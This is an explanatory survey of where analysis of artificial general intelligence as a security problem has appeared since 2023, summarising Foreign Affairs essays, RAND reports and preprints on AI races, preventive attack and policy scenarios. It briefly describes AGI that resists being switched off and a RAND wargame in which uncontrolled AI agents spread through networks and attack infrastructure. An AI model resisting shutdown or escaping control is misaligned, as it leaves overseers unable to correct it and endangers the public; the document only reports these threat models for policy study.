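# Where strategic analysis of artificial general intelligence has been published since 2023: policy magazines, think tanks, self-publication and refereed journals

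## AGI as a security question and the places to publish on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and a few writers hold that such systems already exist. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing number of authors began to treat AGI as a national security problem, a technology that could upset the balance of power between states and that they might race to develop or even fight over. They have published mostly in policy magazines, through research institutes and on their own websites.

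International relations (IR), the academic study of relations between states, seems to have given AGI much less room in its journals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that IR scholars who study AI have looked "overwhelmingly" at its task-specific forms. They give no count, but recent journal pieces fit their judgment. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a contribution to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, discusses algorithms for specific tasks, not AGI. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, introduce a special issue of 13 research articles on AI and the decision to go to war. They limit themselves to existing technologies and call "unfounded" the claims that AGI has arrived or is about to. According to International Security's *Submission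 Guidelines*, Miller also helps to edit that journal, one of the leading ones in the field.

Horowitz has published on AGI elsewhere. In September 2025, he and Lauren Kahn wrote an essay for a policy magazine against what they called the AGI delusion, and he co-edited a collection of papers on the AGI race for the research institute RAND. One scholar's choices prove little, but they suggest that the venue is related to the subject.

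### What the terms mean

Narrow AI performs specific tasks, such as recognizing targets in drone footage. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs. AGI lies between the two, and writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify.

The idea of AGI included military use early on. In 1997, Gubrud wrote of systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes this passage among many other definitions. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and propose testing machines with the cognitive test batteries that psychologists use on people. Rendall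 and colleagues set a higher standard, defining AGI as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Horowitz defines AGI by its ability to follow broad, nonspecific instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms for new problems.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited, shows how loosely the field defines AGI. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers without prescribing a definition. According to the editors, most of the papers' definitions describe a system that performs valuable or important tasks at or beyond human level, with general scope and some autonomy.

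Differences in how AGI is defined matter for the security debate. Two authors can agree about what machines can do but disagree about when AGI will arrive, because one compares the machine with an ordinary graduate and the other with the best expert in each field. The standard also changes over time. Horowitz recalls that chess and then Go counted as tests of machine intelligence until computers won and people began to describe the winners as mere programs. Some researchers reject the comparison with people altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contains a table of well-known definitions with an objection to each, including that human cognition is not itself general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

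### A question about narrow AI and a question about AGI

Whether automated targeting speeds up a crisis is a question about narrow AI, and the tools already exist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven software system to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Horowitz argues that such speed could become dangerous. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it will have no time for a considered decision about its nuclear weapons, and so prepare to launch on warning of an attack or give local commanders launch authority in advance. Hurried leaders also rely more on snap judgment and may defer to the machine. But he adds that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think, and that war plans already allow for rapid conventional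 defeat. He considers the evidence on nuclear systems thin, but researchers can at least study exercises, procurement, operators' habits and old false alarms.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a state would attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI, and whether a state that already had AGI would attack to remain the only one. Both would be preventive wars, which a state begins now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Such a war could start before anyone had used AGI or even finished developing it, because a government would be acting on what it expects its rival to be able to do in some years. Burdette and Demelash therefore set the engineering aside and ask how continued progress toward AGI would affect stability between states. From three scenarios they conclude that the probability of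 war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

### The security argument in four steps

The case for treating AGI as a security problem usually has this form:

1. AGI may come soon.
2. It could shift power between states sharply.
3. The first state to reach it may keep its lead.
4. Rivals may therefore race to get there first, or attack to stop the leader.

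The claim about timing is a technical forecast, and the claim about racing and attacking is about politics. The two claims in between mix the two, because they depend both on what the machines will be able to do and on what governments and armies manage to do with those abilities.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, and many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade. The shortest forecasts rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software, chips and chip factories that produce the next AI systems, so that each round of progress speeds up the next. AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues regard this as a possible early stage of such an explosion.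 Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and IR scholars have no special means of settling the dispute.

The claim about power draws on specific fears. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony on RAND's work to a US Senate subcommittee, asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. He raised the possibility of a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. Others worry that AGI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this unlikely. A defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect critical systems from networks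 and find other ways to deliver a warhead, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation in the real world. A country with a huge lead in AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, AGI might make a state far richer and better armed without letting it dictate to its main competitors.

The belief in a lasting first-mover advantage rests heavily on the intelligence explosion, which would turn a few months' head start into a gap that no rival could close. But Mitre himself notes that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. Rivals may also steal the leader's work. The historical pattern, though good evidence about tanks and aircraft carriers, is weaker evidence about a technology that might speed up its own adoption, so readers' views of the first-mover advantage will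 depend largely on what they think of the technical forecast.

Racing and attacking are familiar subjects in IR. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks of haste. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps collection, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government could attack over a capability that will never exist, or do nothing about a real one. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war.

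They see other obstacles to an attack. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop an AI program. Still, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in an online newsletter, raises a more practical objection to the proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for when to strike.

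An author who wants to publish on the politics of AGI must first either assume the technical forecast or defend it. Burdette and Demelash assume it, which keeps their argument within political science, but a reader who doubts the forecast may ask why the question matters. An author who defends it has to write at length about technical matters on which international relations specialists are not expert.

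### Four routes to print

Policy magazines are periodicals for officials and general readers, and their editors choose what to publish. Foreign Affairs accepts both pitches and finished manuscripts, and asks authors to describe their current and past positions and relevant experience, so editors know who is writing when they judge the text. The magazine has no fact-checkers, relies on authors for accuracy and tries to avoid footnotes. Readers can infer from acceptance that editors thought the subject important, the argument clear and the author worth hearing, but the process doesn't guarantee that a specialist has tested the reasoning.

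A think tank decides for itself what to publish, after checks by its own staff and sometimes by outside readers. At RAND, reviewers apply the *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) when a project begins, while it is under way and again to the finished product. An institute that publishes a full research report is therefore vouching for its methods. Much else appears under the same name, so the type of document is a better guide to how closely it was reviewed than the name of the institute. Mitre's testimony includes a notice that it is not a research publication, and the papers in the Kreps collection were printed as submitted apart from light editing. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd present the newsletter of RAND's AGI initiative as an experiment in other timelines and formats, alongside its longer studies.

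Authors who publish a text themselves, on their own site or on a preprint server, need nobody's approval of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, are two of the most discussed strategy documents on AGI, and both were published this way. Readers cannot treat publication as a sign of quality, so they have to go by the authors' standing, the quality of the argument and the replies of critics. Scholars who may later submit to a journal also use this route. Burdette and Demelash posted their study as a working paper on SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, and the study by Rendall and colleagues is also a preprint. A preprint can be a final product or a stage on the way to one, and readers often cannot tell which from its first page.

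Refereed journals add outside review. At International Security, one or more editors first read the manuscript. If it seems suitable, two or three external reviewers assess it without learning the author's name, so a famous byline cannot sway them. The editors then choose among the manuscripts that the reviewers favored. Acceptance means that these specialists thought the work contributed to the field, though they may not agree with its conclusion. The journal lacks the staff to check all quotations, numbers and citations, so it leaves responsibility for them with the author, much as Foreign Affairs does. Unlike a Foreign Affairs article, however, a journal article has footnotes that a skeptical reader can follow up.

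### Three possible explanations

Several things could explain why writing on AGI is plentiful in the other three venues but scarce in refereed journals. Journals may be slow, with articles that scholars began after 2022 still in review or production. Referees and editors may reject such work, for instance because they consider its forecasts too speculative or its evidence too thin. Or authors may not submit it, because other outlets reach officials sooner or academic careers reward other topics.

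These explanations can all be partly true, and one guideline can contribute to more than one of them. International Security, for example, prefers articles that people will still read in a decade. An editor could reject a paper on AGI for that reason, and an author who has read the guidelines might never submit it. Journals do not normally publish lists of what they decline, so readers cannot tell from a table of contents whether a missing paper was rejected or never written. Preprints help a little because they show that somebody wrote the paper, but they do not show whether any journal received it.

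## Essays in Foreign Affairs and other policy magazines

Foreign Affairs, the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), published many essays on AI and world power between spring 2023 and late 2026. The main essays in 2023 were about AI in general. AGI became a main subject in 2025, and several of those who wrote about it thought Washington was too preoccupied with reaching it first.

### The nuclear precedent in 2023

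In May 2023, Foreign Affairs published an essay that compared US-Chinese competition over AI to the nuclear arms race and warned that haste in Beijing had invited disaster before. In *The AI Power Paradox*, published that August, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) predicted that AI would shift power from governments to the few companies that build it. They wanted those companies to sign international agreements alongside states. They also proposed a scientific panel like the United Nations' climate panel, an arrangement between Washington and Beijing to prevent an arms race, and a board to handle AI crises as financial regulators handle banking crises.

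AGI plays a small part in Bremmer and Suleyman's argument. They define it as the point where AI exceeds human performance "at any given task". They expect it later than autonomous warfare and admit that the danger of AGI escaping human control is speculative.

Bremmer and Suleyman thought nuclear arms control was a poor model for governing AI because private companies control the technology and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, as happened when Meta's Llama leaked within days of its debut. A government can restrict the chips needed to train a model, but running the finished model takes far fewer. Suleyman had an interest in their conclusion that AI developers should help write the rules, since he led the developer Inflection AI, a position the essay discloses.

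Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, consider nuclear history the best guide available. They never use the term AGI, but they mention machines with superhuman capabilities and report that some experts expect machines to set their own objectives within five years. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union, while still racing during the Cold War, discovered that both wanted to keep the bomb from other states and avoid a war by mistake. In their view, only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI models in 2023, so the two had a short time to agree on limits.

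Kissinger and Allison dismiss calls for a pause or a world authority over AI. Moscow rejected a similar plan for nuclear weapons in 1946, and in their view no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They suggest a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi, an advisory group of scientists from both countries and, in the longer run, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

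They also list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: companies lead the work, nobody can count software the way they count missiles, and AI spreads too fast for decades of negotiation. These are serious concessions, because Cold War treaties depended on governments that owned the weapons and could check each other's numbers. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply in the Australian commentary site The Strategist, doubts that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of AI while US export controls were aimed at China.

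### Kahl and Mitre's five races

By 2025 the Trump administration had made winning the AI race a stated goal. Colin Kahl of Stanford and RAND's Jim Mitre answered with *The Real AI Race* (2025) in Foreign Affairs, and summarized their case in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, for the newsletter of RAND's AGI initiative. They define AGI as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Building it is only one of five races that they think the United States is running with China:

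- Innovation, the race for AGI itself. American companies lead, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Kahl and Mitre want the laboratories to have enough computing power, talent and energy, with strict export controls and better protection against spies.
- National security. American agencies lack early access to new models and buy slowly, while Beijing requires civilian and military developers to work together. The remedy they propose is for officials to test frontier models and develop applications jointly with the companies.
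- The economy. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has factories that run around the clock without workers. The United States would need tax credits and grants for AI in industry, and retraining for people who lose their jobs.
- The chips, data centers and technical standards that other countries use. American investors favor rich partners, which leaves China free to offer poorer countries subsidized systems that are good enough. Kahl and Mitre would use government-backed finance to compete there.
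- Safety, where competition tempts both sides to cut corners. They call this a race to the bottom and want Washington to avoid it, through crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China, such as exchanging information about AI incidents.

Kahl and Mitre's case for five races assumes that frontier models will become more accessible, so that reaching AGI first may not be decisive and the country that uses the technology best will win. But an intelligence explosion could also put the leader ahead in factories and the armed forces, in which case the idea of a single race would be nearly right. Some of their recommendations also conflict, because export controls and tight security keep technology at home, while competing to supply other countries' infrastructure requires selling it abroad.

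The essays rely on experience in government and facts about industry. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, as a Carnegie Endowment interviewer noted. That experience gives weight to complaints about slow procurement, but less to a forecast of how quickly China could reproduce AGI.

Kahl's emphasis has changed. In an earlier essay, *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, he described AGI as the equivalent of millions of brilliant minds working at machine speed, and wrote that the United States had no time to spare in devising a strategy. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in January 2026, he objected to treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. According to the Foreign Affairs text, US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about ten percent. Kahl considers this a greater advantage than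 any in the models themselves.

### Planning for the worst

In July 2025, Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, asked how a government should plan when it cannot know where the technology is going. They begin with three presidents whose foreign policy plans were overtaken by events. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a predictable relationship with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they generally had no plan for the hardest scenarios and had to improvise.

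Chorev and Predd think AI, and possibly AGI, could be even more disruptive, and that a crisis could come this decade or even during the current presidential term. They ask officials to debate rival AI strategies with humility, because nobody can be certain how AI will develop or transform national security. They say both enthusiasts and skeptics need to be ready to change their plans, which means thinking ahead about the tradeoffs and geopolitical shifts a president might face and finding practical steps to take now. They expect that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

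Someone who gives AGI only a one in ten chance of arriving soon can still accept this reasoning and want a plan, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. It is harder to say how much preparation is justified. Three cases in which the worst happened do not show how often governments have prepared for disasters that never came. Preparation can also be dangerous if a rival sees it and concludes that Washington is getting ready to act. The analogy with past surprises is a good reason to have plans, but a much weaker reason to choose any particular one.

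### Eight futures and a policy for each

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Sullivan and Feldman try to make planning under uncertainty more systematic. They think people who disagree about AI policy often hold different, unstated beliefs about the future, and they reduce these beliefs to three questions.

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds, and they work out a policy for each world. The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, which for them includes the ability to improve itself repeatedly. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is excellent at some things, such as mathematics or coding, and poor at others, and whose progress stalls for at least a while. The second question is whether rivals can easily catch up after a breakthrough. A rival might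 steal a model or train a weaker one to imitate it, but catching up would be hard if the leader's advantage lay in hardware, expertise and talent. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI widely while it waits to imitate American advances.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Policy that Sullivan and Feldman favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible; guard models and data centers; work with China against loss of control |
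| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead without emergency mobilization; slow development where safety requires it; give allies selective access |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; strengthen cyber, biological and infrastructure defenses; cooperate to keep AI from rogue states and nonstate groups |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Weigh holding back; if the United States does lead, use the short interval to block others or build defenses; invest in robotics |
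| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily; support manufacturing; keep export controls; spread American systems quickly |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; admit partners but keep critical elements at home |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI a pillar of foreign policy; finance infrastructure abroad; open or license safe systems |
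| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default; let expected revenue guide investment |

Sullivan and Feldman think a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project makes sense in only one of the eight worlds. Even there, they leave open whether the government should put all the work in one organization or keep several laboratories competing. If the United States won the race to superintelligence, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it, but they do not say how it could. Burdette and Demelash thought an attack was more likely at that point than during the race.

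The value of export controls depends heavily on how hard it is to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman would enforce them as strictly as possible in World One and keep them in World Five. In World Seven, China could get around the controls by copying, and they might also hinder the spread of American systems. In World Three, chip controls would be essentially useless if China had developed an alternative to American computing hardware, but they could still delay it if it was catching up through theft or imitation.

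To turn the table into a strategy, officials would choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They would then prepare for the most dangerous worlds, even improbable ones, and prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change, such as how fast rivals reproduce new capabilities, and revise their estimates of how likely each world is. Chorev and Predd's advice about bad outcomes becomes one step in this longer procedure, which also includes a check on the advice's drawbacks.

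The procedure does not settle which policy is right, because Sullivan and Feldman assign no probabilities. Two officials can use the same table and recommend opposite policies, though they would know why they disagreed. The answers to the three questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, which would make World Two short-lived. American export controls change how hard it is to catch up, and Sullivan was national security adviser when the government introduced the October 2022 controls on chips. All eight policies serve a goal that Sullivan and Feldman take as given, a lasting American advantage over China.

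Sullivan's next essay on technology, "The Tech High Ground" (May/June 2026), is less focused on AI. It is about rivalry with China in several fields, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and clean energy.

### Doubts about arriving first

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote "The AI Trilemma" for Foreign Affairs in 2026, shares the skepticism of Horowitz and Kahn's September 2025 essay against the AGI delusion. He explained what he calls a "singularity delusion" in a June 2026 conversation with the magazine's editor, which the Council on Foreign Relations later released on its podcast. Believers in a decisive race expect an intelligence explosion to put the leader out of reach. Mallaby answers that the owner of the best model still has to put it to use. Companies must settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers consent to the use of their data, and the country must build data centers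 and power supplies.

Believers reply that a sufficiently intelligent model will find its own way around these obstacles. Mallaby doubts it, because people will insist on supervision and institutions will argue over how to adopt the technology. That is plausible for an economy with millions of separate users, but a single intelligence agency with a cyberweapon would face fewer such obstacles. Mallaby himself fears that Anthropic's model Mythos could destabilize the internet if it got loose, so he accepts that some dangerous uses do not require wide adoption.

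He also uses nuclear history to question the value of a lead over China. He argues that the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly, so a somewhat stronger China might make relations more stable. But the United States was already at war in 1945, and it kept its monopoly for four years after Nagasaki without using the bomb again. Mallaby worries more that criminals and terrorists will obtain freely downloadable models, and he would relax chip controls a little in return for Chinese help in preventing that.

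Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt (2026) suggest in *AI Empires*, an October essay, that the decisive question may be who can finance the competition, rather than who reaches AGI first. Their examples come from the history of empires. In 1906 Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought, which made Britain's existing fleet obsolete and let Germany compete on nearly equal terms. British naval spending about doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was taking on old-age pensions. From such cases Ferguson and his coauthors derive another trilemma, in which a great power can have two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. They add that the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than on defense.

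The financial argument depends on the best AI continuing to require enormous amounts of chips and energy, so a cheap way to reach the same results would weaken it. The essay has circulated widely. The Chinese site Huxiu published a translation within three days, with an introduction that objects to calling China an empire, and the Russian site InoSMI published one in December.

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) write about AI in general, and they too think the American lead is less secure than it looks. According to a Foreign Affairs summary, they warn that the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits and call for a new bargain between the government and the technology companies.

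So the magazine published more than one side. The Council on Foreign Relations still prints the founding editor's 1922 statement that Foreign Affairs takes responsibility for giving its authors' views a chance to appear, but not for the views themselves. Yet much of the disagreement is about how the United States should compete with China, and criticism of the competition itself is easier to find elsewhere. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), in the legal and security publication Lawfare, argues that the race is not worth running. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), in the magazine Noema, attacks technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

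No title in the July/August or September/October 2026 issues of Foreign Affairs mentions AGI or superintelligence, although one essay is about the economic shock from AI and another is about the use of AI to make biological weapons.

### Who the authors are

The posts below are mostly those the authors held when they wrote, with earlier government or company jobs where these bear on the subject.

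| Date | Authors | Posts | AGI or AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Bremmer and Suleyman | President of Eurasia Group and GZERO Media; chief executive of Inflection AI | AI in general, with AGI as a distant risk |
| October 2023 | Kissinger and Allison | Former secretary of state; Harvard scholar | AI in general |
| 2025 | Kahl and Mitre | Stanford professor and former Pentagon policy chief; RAND | AGI, as one race of five |
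| July 2025 | Chorev and Predd | Both RAND | AI, including possible AGI |
| November 2025 | Buchanan and Collins | Buchanan formerly led AI policy at the White House | AI in general |
| January 2026 | Sullivan and Feldman | Harvard professor and former national security adviser; Yale law student who built AI systems for the government | Superintelligence, and futures without it |
| 2026 | Mallaby | CFR fellow | AGI, as a doubtful goal |
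| October 2026 | Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt | Hoover Institution historian; Oxford doctoral candidate; former chief executive of Google | AI in general, with AGI in passing |

Three of the four people who wrote the essays on five races and on planning for the worst work at RAND. RAND lists Chorev and Predd's essay in its catalogue as an external publication, and Mitre and Predd introduced the newsletter in which Kahl and Mitre summarized theirs. When the same argument appears in Foreign Affairs and in a RAND paper, it may therefore come from the same people. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, posted an extract from the May 2023 essay online. Mallaby is a fellow of the organization that owns Foreign Affairs, and Schmidt also co-wrote the self-published *Superintelligence Strategy*.

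Kahl, Buchanan and Sullivan all served in the Biden administration. Their experience is useful evidence about how Washington works, but it comes from a single administration. When Kahl and Sullivan both write that chip controls have held China back, they are assessing a policy of the administration they worked for.

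## Reports from RAND and other think tanks

RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Mitre and Predd say its task is to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They acknowledge that the timing and consequences are uncertain, but consider AI that can replace or surpass people technically credible. They argue that assuming otherwise would leave the United States without ideas when AGI arrived.

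In 2025 the initiative was part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and it is now a separate center. It publishes research reports, shorter essays, working papers and a newsletter. Its staff have also run hundreds of crisis simulations for officials, executives, academics and foreign partners, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Some of the newer work is about the debate over AGI itself. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to move that polarized debate toward concrete strategies.

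### Who pays for the work

RAND does much of its research for government clients, but its own staff initiated these reports. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) states that its funding came from RAND's operating income and from philanthropic gifts made or recommended by DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the same list and adds Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both reports state that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

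Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reports one gift of $6 million to RAND under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he chose, and he allocated it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Such funding can affect what RAND studies without influencing its conclusions, because it lets RAND study AGI at length when a government client might have paid for work on more immediate problems. The funding therefore helps explain why RAND publishes so much on AGI, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a particular finding.

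### Mitre and Predd's five problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which later RAND reports often cite. Mitre took the same list to the Senate a month later:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its owner a decisive weapon, such as the means to carry out a disabling cyberattack. That could upset the military balance in important regions and speed up the race.
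2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes a country powerful. It could favor forces that hide or forces that find them, a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, central command or local command. The countries that adapt best would gain, whether or not they had AGI first.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as computer malware. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but AI agents could help with some of the tasks too.
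4. Artificial entities. An AGI might act in the world on its own account, pursue goals that its designers did not intend and resist being switched off.
5. Instability. Governments and companies might bring on a conflict merely by racing, since each would have to guess how close the others were.

Mitre and Predd argue that planning is justified while forecasts are still in dispute, because AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound. They do not claim that any of this will happen. Mitre suggested that the Pentagon use the list to check its next National Defense Strategy.

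The checklist is useful because the problems interfere with one another. Mitre told an audience in June 2025 that progress on one could make another worse. For instance, a government that hurried to build a wonder weapon before its rivals would add to the instability, and one that spread AGI widely through its economy and armed forces would give more people a chance to misuse it. But the list has no ranking or probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on each problem. The first two items also rest on different ideas about the race, since being first matters most if AGI yields a wonder weapon, but adopting it well matters most if the change is systemic.

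### When a state might attack

Burdette and Demelash's working paper, posted in May 2025, deals with the fifth problem. They examine which conditions would tempt a government to use force over AGI, using a framework from existing research on preventive war. They cite several articles from International Organization, a leading international relations journal, on why states fight and how they respond to a rival's nuclear program.

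Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, lists the paper's four variables. The first is the size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power. The second is whether an attack would work. A strike that delayed a rival's program by a few months would achieve little, particularly if the rival could rebuild in secret. The third is what the attacker would lose, including through retaliation. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, in which case they may prefer to fight while they are still strong.

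Burdette and Demelash applied these variables to their three scenarios and arrived at the low estimate of the risk of war mentioned earlier. An attack makes sense only if several conditions hold at once, and a government that feared a large shift in power might still find that the losses from using force would be too great or that force would not work. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the country that develops it first to keep them.

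Their other finding, that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is likelier than war to prevent one, has a plausible explanation. A government that has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have gained better means of attack, whereas a government trying to stop a rival from building AGI must act on a forecast, possibly against a stronger opponent. If the finding is right, the years after the first AGI is built deserve at least as much attention as the race to build it.

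A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but refers to "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war". The change matters because a government might sabotage a data center without wanting a war.

This kind of analysis can identify what would push leaders toward an attack and what would hold them back. But because there are no past cases involving AGI, rating the probability "low" is a judgment, not a measurement. The older cases may also mislead, since a uranium enrichment plant is a large physical target, whereas a country could continue AI research with copied software and chips in another building.

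According to Import AI, the paper implies that if belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely, experts who convince governments that AGI is coming may be increasing the danger. The newsletter does not recommend keeping officials uninformed, which would be hard while the companies advertise AGI as their goal. The concern also applies to RAND's own work, much of which is meant to make officials take AGI seriously.

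### Rehearsing a crisis

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players take the role of a government caught unprepared. Smith and colleagues expect Washington to develop most of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to legislate for all of them beforehand. They think games suit this problem because players can help researchers discover which factors matter before anyone knows how those factors are related.

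Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur abroad, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to seize factories, and they do not communicate or reveal any motive.

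RAND ran this scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth group were officials, while the third group included only one official.

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would have needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it, so the players asked for faster ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was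 responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of military communications.

Shutting down infected machines proved harder than the players had hoped. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off, and many of the machines belonged to private companies or came from abroad. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, but participants in two of the exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became common. Players in every group wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing made them favor more aggressive action.

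*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a second scenario, about the race with China. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government help because it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI.

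Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures to get it. Players' expectations about that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but unsettle relations with China. Those most worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently.

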